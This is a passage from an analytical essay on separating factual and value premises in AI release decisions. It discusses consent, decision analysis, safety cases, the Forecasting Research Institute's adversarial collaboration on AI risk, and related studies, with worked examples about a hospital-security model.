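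These are good reasons to give regulators more staff and to publish their reasoning. They are weaker reasons to let companies choose the risk limit, because a regulator can set it and leave much of the measuring to people who know the models. A harder problem is that a regulator answers only to its own country. An American agency that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic would also be accepting it for people in Kenya and Peru who had no vote.

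### Asking the people at risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström argues that when Sam Altman decides whether to release a new model, he may be risking the lives of eight billion people, and he has asked almost none of them.

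Häggström accepts that the taxi's risk is known while the model's is not, and that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver because the probability is unknown, the stakes are much greater and permission is missing. It is less clear that the model's larger potential benefits also support restraint. If the driver refuses to jump, the passengers lose five minutes, but withholding a model that could cure diseases might lead to the deaths of other people, who have not consented to the delay.

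Consent in the medical sense is hard to extend to everyone on Earth, because if each person had a veto, one refusal would stop almost any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an arrangement without vetoes should not be called informed consent, since people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later reply to Bostrom, Häggström made this a demand for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

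A majority vote can impose a risk on the minority who voted against taking it, which is what individual consent was supposed to prevent. No institution can hold a world election, and voters can't be well informed about a probability that experts put anywhere from almost nothing to near certainty. Voting for governments that promise a particular limit on risk would be more practical than voting on each release, but it would return the decision to regulators, whose authority would come from consent.

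Like any right against risk, the consent view needs a threshold. Häggström wouldn't object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe, which he says is smaller than the chance of starting one by crossing the street.

He doesn't say above what level permission becomes necessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would have only about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98³⁵). A limit of one in a million per release would avoid that, but with eight billion people alive it would still mean 8,000 expected deaths each time. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying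 tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

### What a poll can settle

Häggström cites articles from 2023 and 2025 about American and British opinion, and says that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. These polls are evidence that companies are taking risks the public in their own countries would not choose. That is a reason for governments to pay attention, but it doesn't show where they should set a limit.

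Polls, like open letters, do not show people's reasons. Of two people who want AI companies to slow down, one may think the chance of extinction is 20% and accept up to 2%, while the other thinks it is 0.1% and accepts at most one in a million. Both would give the same answer in a poll, but only the second has a stricter view of acceptable risk than Aaronson's.

A better survey would give everyone the same forecast and ask whether the model should be released. It might describe a model that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, then vary the probability until people changed their minds. The answers would measure values more directly, although they would still depend on the wording, and people can find small probabilities hard to picture. A government would have to decide whether a majority is enough, and whether to give extra weight to the people with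 the most to lose. If it surveyed only its own citizens, it would leave out most of the people a pandemic could kill.

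## Methods for making each premise explicit

In the 1970s, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried a two-part method on a real dispute. One part is to ask experts what each option would do, and leave the choice between options to someone else. The other is to give people a forecast and then ask what they value. Decision analysts, drug regulators and safety engineers also have ways of writing down the premises of a decision, and a developer could use any of them for a release.

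### The Denver police's bullets

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition. Its chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, claiming they were better at stopping a person from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts, and the hearings became arguments about the merits of particular bullets.

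Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that Hammond and Adelman thought people were wrongly treating what a police bullet should achieve and what each bullet does as a single question. Policy makers were judging ballistics without the qualifications to do so, and ballistics experts were making policy decisions poorly.

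Hammond and Adelman first identified the three properties of a bullet that mattered to the policy makers: how well it stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each property, and Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, giving each property equal weight. The bullet they recommended was better at stopping people than the police department's standard bullet, and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

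Such a bullet could exist because stopping someone depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends on how far the bullet penetrates. Since the new bullet was better than the old one on all three properties, it would have scored higher under any weights. The weights mattered only for choosing between new bullets, as these invented scores out of 100 show.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Average of all three | Average if the two kinds of harm count as one |
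|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 40 | 40 | 36.7 | 35 |
| New A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New B | 90 | 35 | 35 | 53.3 | 62.5 |

Equal weights are as much a value premise as any others, even though they look neutral. In Denver, the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. One person might therefore object that equal weights count the same thing twice, and prefer bullet B. Another might prefer bullet A because a wounded suspect and a wounded bystander are different harms, even if the same bullet is bad for both.

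Adelman concluded from this study and similar ones that policy makers should be responsible for value judgements and technical experts for factual ones. The environmental researcher Thomas Dietz similarly argues, in Michigan State University's *Better scientific policy decisions start with knowing facts from values*, that scientists can speak with authority about facts but everyone is qualified to speak about values.

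Critics doubt that experts' predictions can be separated so fully from policy makers' value judgements. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2020), a reply to MacGillivray's defence of neutral risk assessment, argues that scientific enquiry contains trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The Denver ratings illustrate the problem, because nobody can rate the chance of a "serious" injury without deciding how bad an injury has to be to count as serious. Policy makers could supply that definition, but they would then have to do more than choose three weights, and the experts would have to notice which of their questions depend on value judgements and refer those to the policy makers.

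### Wording a prediction so that evidence could refute it

Experts can't usefully rate a claim if they don't know what would count against it. In the 1970s the sociologist Allan Mazur tested whether a neutral referee could get hostile experts to state their factual disagreements clearly. The experts disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around new high-voltage power lines were dangerous. Two of them, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, were critics of the lines, and the other four had argued that the fields were not hazardous. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) described the test in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*.

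Marino and Becker's first list claimed that such electromagnetic fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from power lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show these effects are harmless. Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable. To refute "can", they would have had to prove that no effect of any kind exists. "Likely" had no cut-off, and "biological effects" could mean almost anything.

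According to the revised list, people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in their growth, stress, nervous system, heart function and behaviour. The list gave examples of how to measure each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third wanted a complete list of measurements, because otherwise the critics could respond to every negative result by suggesting something else to measure. The exchange also settled one dispute. Marino and Becker believed that one expert considered such effects impossible, but that expert told Mazur this was not so. The two sides had been arguing for about three years with almost no direct contact.

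People often make claims about AI that are hard to refute. "This model could help attackers" is nearly impossible to disprove, and "This model makes hacking up to ten times faster" would be true even if the model made hacking only 1% faster. A more testable version might be "In a trial with 200 computing students, those who have this model will break into the test network at least twice as often as those who have the best model already public." An argument about release would still need a premise connecting the students' results to what criminals would do, but both sides would know in advance which results would count against the claim.

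The revised list was clearly worded, but the experts who thought the lines were safe still refused to debate it in public. One feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Mazur and colleagues think that settling the facts may not serve either side in such a dispute, but that it helps undecided members of the public.

### Decision analysis

In a decision analysis, an analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each. Experts supply the probabilities of the outcomes, and the people entitled to judge the outcomes supply the weights. The analyst calculates which option does best, then runs a sensitivity analysis, varying each input to see which changes would make a different option best.

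Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Hospitals could use it to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to exploit them. The developer can withhold the model for a year, host it as a monitored service, or publish the weights. Publishing would help more hospitals, because some may not send their code to an outside company, but nobody could monitor how criminals used it. The experts' estimates for the year are as follows.

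| Option | Injuries prevented | Added chance of an attack | Injuries if there is an attack | Expected injuries caused | Net injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Host | 5 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Publish the weights | 8 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | −2 |

A panel of citizens has decided that every injury counts equally, so the developer should host the model. The next table shows how much each input would have to change to alter that recommendation if the others stayed the same.

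| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if hosted | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | Above 0.5%, withhold |
| Chance of an attack if published | 1% | 0.3% to 3% | Below 0.5%, publish |
| Injuries in an attack | 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 | Above 2,500, withhold; below 375, publish |
| Injuries prevented if hosted | 5 | 3 to 8 | Below 2, withhold |
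| Injuries prevented if published | 8 | 5 to 12 | Above 13, publish |
| Weight of an injury caused, compared with one prevented | 1 | 1 to 3 | Above 2.5, withhold; below 0.375, publish |

Varying either estimate of the benefits within its plausible range would not change the verdict, so another month of studying hospitals would not help with this decision. Three other inputs could change the verdict. Two are predictions, whose ranges more research might narrow, and the third is the weight, which only the panel can settle.

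"Net three injuries prevented" sounds far more precise than the guesses behind it. A developer can partly avoid this by reporting the input values at which the verdict changes instead of the score. "Hosting is better than withholding unless the chance of an attack is above 0.5%" is useful even to someone who trusts the 0.2% estimate only roughly. But the plausible ranges for the inputs are guesses too, and varying one input at a time can make a verdict look more robust than it is. If the chance of an attack on the hosted model is 0.4%, hosting still prevents one injury on balance. If an injury caused counts 1.5 times as much as one prevented, hosting still scores 2. If both are true, it scores 5 − 4 × 1.5 = −1, and the developer should withhold the model.

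Some experts prefer not to give a probability until their research is finished. *Research Implications of Science-Informed, Value-Based Decision Making* recommends that scientists act as "guardians of uncertainty" who supply the best current probabilities at every stage of their research. If they don't, a decision-maker with a deadline will use a guess from someone who knows less.

The results also depend on which options and harms the analyst listed. If nobody had thought of hosting the model, the analysis would have recommended withholding it. Leaving a harm off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

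### Getting the weights

A weight may not exist until an interviewer asks for it, unlike a probability, which has a right answer even if nobody knows it. Suppose a panel member has never considered how much worse it is to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one, and she says "three times" because it sounds reasonable. With that weight, hosting a model that injures two people and spares five scores 5 − 2 × 3 = −1. But when the interviewer asks whether she would host such a model, she says yes.

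The interviewer can point out the conflict and let her change either answer. Adelman's lessons from Denver include this kind of feedback, and in the 1970s Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer developed a computer program for it called POLICY. People used it to describe how they judged a question, compare their approach with someone else's and see the effect of changing it. She may still have made up her final weight during the interview, but she will have chosen it knowing what it implies. If she can't decide between 2 and 3, the developer should know, because the verdict changes at 2.5.

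Another method is to infer from people's judgements how much weight they give to each factor. In a 1954 study by one of Hammond's students, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to an inkblot test. According to Dhami and Mumpower, a statistical model was fitted to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients to find how much weight the clinician gave to different features of the responses. The model was then used to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39, with a typical correlation of 0.85. Some clinicians relied on features that were no guide to intelligence.

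Researchers also use this approach for judgements that, unlike intelligence scores, can't be checked against a correct answer. An analyst could ask the panel to accept or reject 40 invented releases with different benefits, dangers and victims, and then calculate how much each factor seemed to matter to them. The analyst needs to design the cases carefully, because if every dangerous model is also very useful, nobody can tell how much the danger counted.

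Inferring weights this way also shows how consistently a person applies them. In experiments, Brehmer paired people who had learned to weigh the same evidence differently. Over a series of cases their weights became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the new weights less consistently than the old ones. A written formula would have removed the disagreement caused by this inconsistency.

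Some values, such as a right not to face a serious danger without consent, are constraints rather than weights. The analyst should record these constraints, remove the options that violate them and compare the rest. A limit of 0.5% on the added chance of an attack would rule out publishing but not hosting, while a limit of 0.1% would rule out both. In Denver, someone who thought the police must never use an outlawed kind of bullet would have wanted such bullets removed before anyone added up the scores.

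### A drug regulator's table

Drug regulators also have to weigh benefits against harms, and they often do it without a formula. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a table with four rows: the condition the drug treats, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column is for evidence and uncertainties, and the other is for conclusions and reasons. A completed table for the hosted version of the hospital model might look like this.

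| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Attacks disrupted 30 hospitals last year. Nobody knows how many patients came to harm. | The problem is serious enough to justify some new risk. |
| What hospitals can use already | Older public models find about half as many of the flaws. | Existing tools leave too many hospitals exposed. |
| Benefit | The model would prevent about 5 injuries a year, and plausibly 3 to 8. | The benefit is worthwhile. |
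| Risk and safeguards | The model adds a 0.2% chance of an attack injuring about 1,000 people. Monitoring may miss skilled attackers. | The risk is acceptable if the developer monitors use and can switch the service off. |

The left-hand column contains mostly empirical premises. The conclusions in the right-hand column depend on value premises, which are easy to spot from words such as "serious", "too many", "worthwhile" and "acceptable". A critic can accept everything on the left and still say which conclusion on the right is wrong.

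The table can accommodate unquantifiable uncertainties, such as how skilled the attackers are, better than a decision analysis can. But it does not show the most risk the developer would accept for a given benefit. A reader can see that the developer thinks preventing five injuries justifies a 0.2% chance of an attack, but not whether it would also accept a 0.4% chance. The developer could fix this by adding a sentence to the last row, such as "The risk would be unacceptable above 0.5%."

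### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually build one from claims, arguments and evidence. They divide a top claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

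For the hospital model, the top claim might be "The hosted model is acceptably safe for hospital software teams to use for one year." The developer could support it with four smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will rarely get an account | Hired testers tried the methods that criminals use | All 50 attempts failed |
| Monitoring will stop most misuse of a stolen account | Testers with accounts behaved as attackers would | Monitors stopped 45 of 50 attempts |
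| The model adds at most a 0.2% chance of an attack | The developer combined the test results with the likely number of attackers | Estimates from security experts |
| An added chance of 0.2% is acceptable | It is below the developer's limit of 0.3% | None |

The first three claims are empirical, so critics can challenge the evidence for them. For example, 50 failures in 50 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. The fourth claim contains the value premise behind "acceptably safe". No test could show that 0.3% is the right limit, so the developer has to argue for it, perhaps by showing that hospital patients had agreed to it. Lee and colleagues include normative arguments in their list of argument types, so a safety case can contain this reasoning. But a developer can also write "acceptably safe" in the top-level claim and never justify "acceptably".

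Developers sometimes avoid choosing a limit by arguing that a new system is no more dangerous than the one people already use. Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody formally certified the existing system. The comparison supports calling the new system acceptably safe only if the existing one is acceptably safe, which is another value premise.

A safety case also needs a standard of proof. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose that an organisation should act only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the action is above a threshold. They leave the level to the organisation, but say it should be set in advance and be higher when more is at stake. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy, but only one can justify a confident decision to use it, because it introduced the AI in a randomised trial and records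 every case where a doctor overrules it. The other hospital has only the accuracy figure.

The hospital developer therefore has to choose how much risk is acceptable and how sure it must be that the risk is no higher. If it is 95% sure of each of the three empirical claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it can be only about 86% sure that all three are true (0.95³). Deciding whether 86% is enough is a value judgement, which a reader who sees three claims at 95% could easily overlook.

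Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft's controls to a detailed specification. A company may update its model without telling anyone, including a hospital whose software depends on it. The safety case should therefore state which version it covers and what would make it invalid.

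### What developers' own documents state

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 give more information about what their models can do than about how much danger the companies will accept. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, for example, quantifies severity but not acceptable probability. A safety case for the hospital model written to that standard could define an attack precisely and still lack the 0.3% limit. Anthropic came closer to stating a value premise when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the decision showed which mistake it considered worse, though not by how much.

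A more basic objection to all these documents is that developers write them about their own products. A drug company supplies the data and the FDA's reviewers draw the conclusions, whereas an AI developer may choose the claims, hire the testers and set the limit itself. Sensitivity analysis even shows the developer which estimate to adjust to get the result it wants. A developer that wanted to publish the hospital model's weights would only have to persuade itself that the chance of an attack was just under 0.5% instead of 1%.

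Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case, and that a registry store the approved ones so that overseers can compare them. A checker might discover that the 50 attempts to get an account were all crude. Judging the 0.3% limit would be harder, because a checker can say that a limit is too loose only by applying an outside standard, such as a law.

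### The same release under each method

For the hospital model, all three methods support hosting, but they would give a board of directors different documents.

| Method | What the board would read | What it could leave unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis | Hosting prevents three injuries on balance. Withhold the model if an injury caused counts more than 2.5 times as much as one prevented. | Whether anyone may add up injuries to different people, and whether the possible victims agreed |
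| Drug regulator's table | Host the model with monitoring, for the reasons given in each row. | How much larger the risk would have to be to change the conclusion |
| Safety case | The hosted model is acceptably safe for this use, because the added risk is below 0.3%. | Where the limit came from, and whether the model does any good |

The safety case omits the five injuries prevented, which is the easiest gap to overlook. A useless model with the same risk would therefore pass just as easily. To address this, Srivastava and Sah would decide separately whether a system may operate and whether it is worth paying for. That helps a company manage its budget, but a board deciding on a release still has to compare the benefit with the risk to other people. A board could combine the methods, using a safety case to support the 0.2% estimate and a decision analysis to weigh it against the benefits.

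Even a board that used all three methods would leave some premises unwritten. The estimate that an attack would injure 1,000 people depends on how many hospitals keep paper records, how quickly ambulances can reach other hospitals, and hundreds of similar facts. Each of these could also involve a value judgement, such as whether a delayed operation counts as an injury.

Mazur and colleagues sensibly argue that total separation is unnecessary, because values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in with the facts without doing harm. For example, a company doesn't need to write down that injuries are bad. But if some of the hospitals at risk are in another country, and one director thinks the company should count only patients at home, the company has to state in its minutes that every injury counts the same.

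## Whether the parties disagree about facts or about values

After a board has written down all its premises, it still has to find out which ones its members disagree about. Suppose one director of the hospital-software company wants to publish the model's weights and another wants only to host the model. They could argue about open science, foreign criminals and the company's reputation without mentioning anything that would change either's mind.

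### Cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their view on the main question. "The chance of an attack is below 0.5%" is a crux for the first director if she would stop wanting to publish on learning that the chance was higher. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure called double crux, in which two people look for a single claim that is a crux for both of them.

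In CFAR's example, two people disagree about school uniforms. One favours uniforms because he thinks they stop rich and poor pupils from judging each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about this effect, the question of whether it exists is a double crux. They still disagree, but they now know what evidence to look for.

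To find a crux, a claim that would change their minds if it turned out differently, the two people define their terms and pick a specific case. Each lists their cruxes separately, and then they compare lists. They imagine the claim being true and then false, and check whether they really would change their minds. If the claim is too vague to investigate, they look for another one beneath it. Some views have no single crux, since a person may have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough.

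In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien admits that nobody has formally studied the method. Sabien also argues that if two moral and intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, because otherwise they would already agree. That follows only if all moral people have the same values. CFAR advises people to discuss what they could observe instead of what is good or bad, which helps them find factual cruxes but makes it easy to miss a value crux.

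Asking what evidence would change a person's mind about a crux helps show whether it concerns facts or values. Security experts could persuade the first director that the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. If the second director's crux is that no company may expose patients to a serious danger without asking them, the experts can't settle it by measuring anything. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an attack might change her vote but not his.

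### How much an answer would change

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures of how much a question matters. Value of information is how far one person expects the answer to change their estimate. Value of discrimination is how far the answer would close the gap between two people's estimates.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. On average, she expects her estimate to change by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

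Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If an answer moves someone's probability from p to q, the size of the change is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the value of information is the average of this over the possible answers. For the forecaster it is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% of the maximum. Few questions do much better, because an answer that would shock someone is usually one they don't expect to get.

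Value of discrimination measures how much learning the answer to a question would reduce two people's disagreement on average, and it is negative if they would disagree more. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is: Alice says 1% and Bob says 44%. Once they know in 2030 whether it happened, they will both put the chance of extinction at 90% or both put it below 1%, so nearly all of their disagreement will be gone.

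Both measures concern beliefs rather than decisions. If the break-even probability is 1%, a question that could move somebody from 1.2% to 0.8% could decide a release. The forecaster's question would not affect the decision, even though it might score much higher on this scale.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its earlier forecasting tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer together, and critics suspected that the two groups hadn't understood each other.

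The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group were mainly AI safety researchers. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through the wider effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, and helped the researchers think of about 250 possible cruxes.

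The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

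Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain it either, because the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

The best short-term crux was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close 5.35% of the gap between the median pair of opponents. The pair's figures follow, under the aliases the report gave them.

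| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, so the calculation uses a figure in between, about 22%. The average gap after 2030 is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than now.

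Even that one point depends on how the two probabilities are combined. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because she expects the evidence to raise her estimate as much as to lower it. The expected convergence therefore comes from giving weight to Blake's prediction that testers will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less, which would move her estimate towards Blake's rather than bring both to the middle.

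### Which questions divided them

The next table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions about 2030. The median can come from a different participant in each column, so the figures don't always average out exactly.

| By 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics, concerned | Sceptics' risk if it does, if it doesn't | Concerned group's risk if it does, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
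| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1%, 0.1% | 25%, 22.8% |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | 10%, 80% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 21%, 21% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.1% | 20%, 23.8% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3%, 20% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 6%, 32.4% |

The groups were 70 points apart on whether the United States would require testing, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of the risk. People could argue about such a law without learning why they disagree about AI.

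For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would take notice if safety researchers became less worried. The answer to the question about safety researchers would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the sceptic in that pair would ignore it.

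Some of these questions already have partial answers. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which neither group thought likely, but this hardly matters to either group's estimate. By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed testing requirements, but none had become law. One of the five safety researchers, Nate Soares, was still arguing publicly in March 2026 that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Unless he changes his mind, three of the other four would have to halve their estimates.

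The METR question may be hard to settle even in 2030, because two people could look at the same test results and each think their own prediction was right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant only that spare copies would start up when someone switched one off, or that the AI could break into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers.

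People can also agree that something has happened but disagree about its implications. The institute asked the 22 participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

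### A thousand years and many steps

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of these and the median concerned participant gave 40%, though the groups expected the danger at very different times.

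| Chance of at least one such disaster | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a developer deciding whether to release a model next month, this four-century gap matters far more than the similarities between their forecasts. If the sceptics are right, there is a lot of time to learn from smaller accidents.

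The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires ten independent events, each 80% likely, its probability is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If survival requires ten such events, the probability of extinction is about 89%. Someone who distrusts long arguments might ignore both figures and start from how rarely the world changes suddenly.

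This disagreement is about evidence rather than values, but a new test of a model wouldn't settle it. Someone could study how often similar chains of reasoning were right in the past, but the two groups would probably disagree about which cases count as similar.

The 2024 report's subtitle refers to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, but the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*), mentions only its "limits".

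### Four hundred podcasts

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers and executives often talk about AI for hours. Their September 2026 revision covers almost all of the podcast's first 493 episodes.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke the arguments into premises, and a third model merged the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to assume but didn't state. They then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root if settling another would not make it disappear.

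| Kind of premise at the root | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Value | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. On extinction, value judgements made up 16.6% of the premises but only 11.1% of the root disagreements, so speakers disagreed about values less often than their reliance on them would suggest. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

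Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. The founder of one companion app said that it reduced loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from a machine was the kind of good that human company provides. That part of the study used only 65 opposing conclusions, too few to show that values play an unusually large part in this debate.

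One objection is that people rarely state their values, so a transcript will make them seem to agree. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5% of value premises were implicit, and reply that their models filled these in. But a model that has to infer a speaker's values will tend to supply something nearly everyone accepts, such as that extinction is bad. It cannot ask the speaker how much risk of extinction they would accept in return for a cure for cancer. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted for 30 speakers and fully accepted 196 of 200, but they could not ask the speakers either.

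The percentages also give every disagreement equal weight. If two guests differ on eight predictions and one value, and the value decides their view of a release, the percentages will make the dispute look almost entirely factual.

Koçak and colleagues also point out that the institute's project reached the same conclusion, although its participants had months to bring up their values. This support is weaker than it seems, because the project's main question was how likely a catastrophe is. Two people with opposite values and the same beliefs should give the same answer to that question, so any disagreement over it would naturally show up as a difference in forecasts.

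### An evening at Harvard

A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), looked at how quickly people's estimates can move by surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 more.

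Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, which overstates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people didn't change their answer.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
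|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts is based on two people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the speaker helped write the study, and some people may have felt they ought to sound persuaded. No second group heard a talk by a sceptic, and such a talk might well have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

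Still, newcomers changed their estimates more in an hour than most of the institute's forecasters did in eight weeks. A government that polls people who know little about AI may be measuring which argument they heard last. Newcomers also became more confident, although they had heard mostly one side and could not check whether their new estimates were better.

The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The answer depends on values as well as forecasts, but respondents could agree without giving anything up.

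### Agreement without a trade-off

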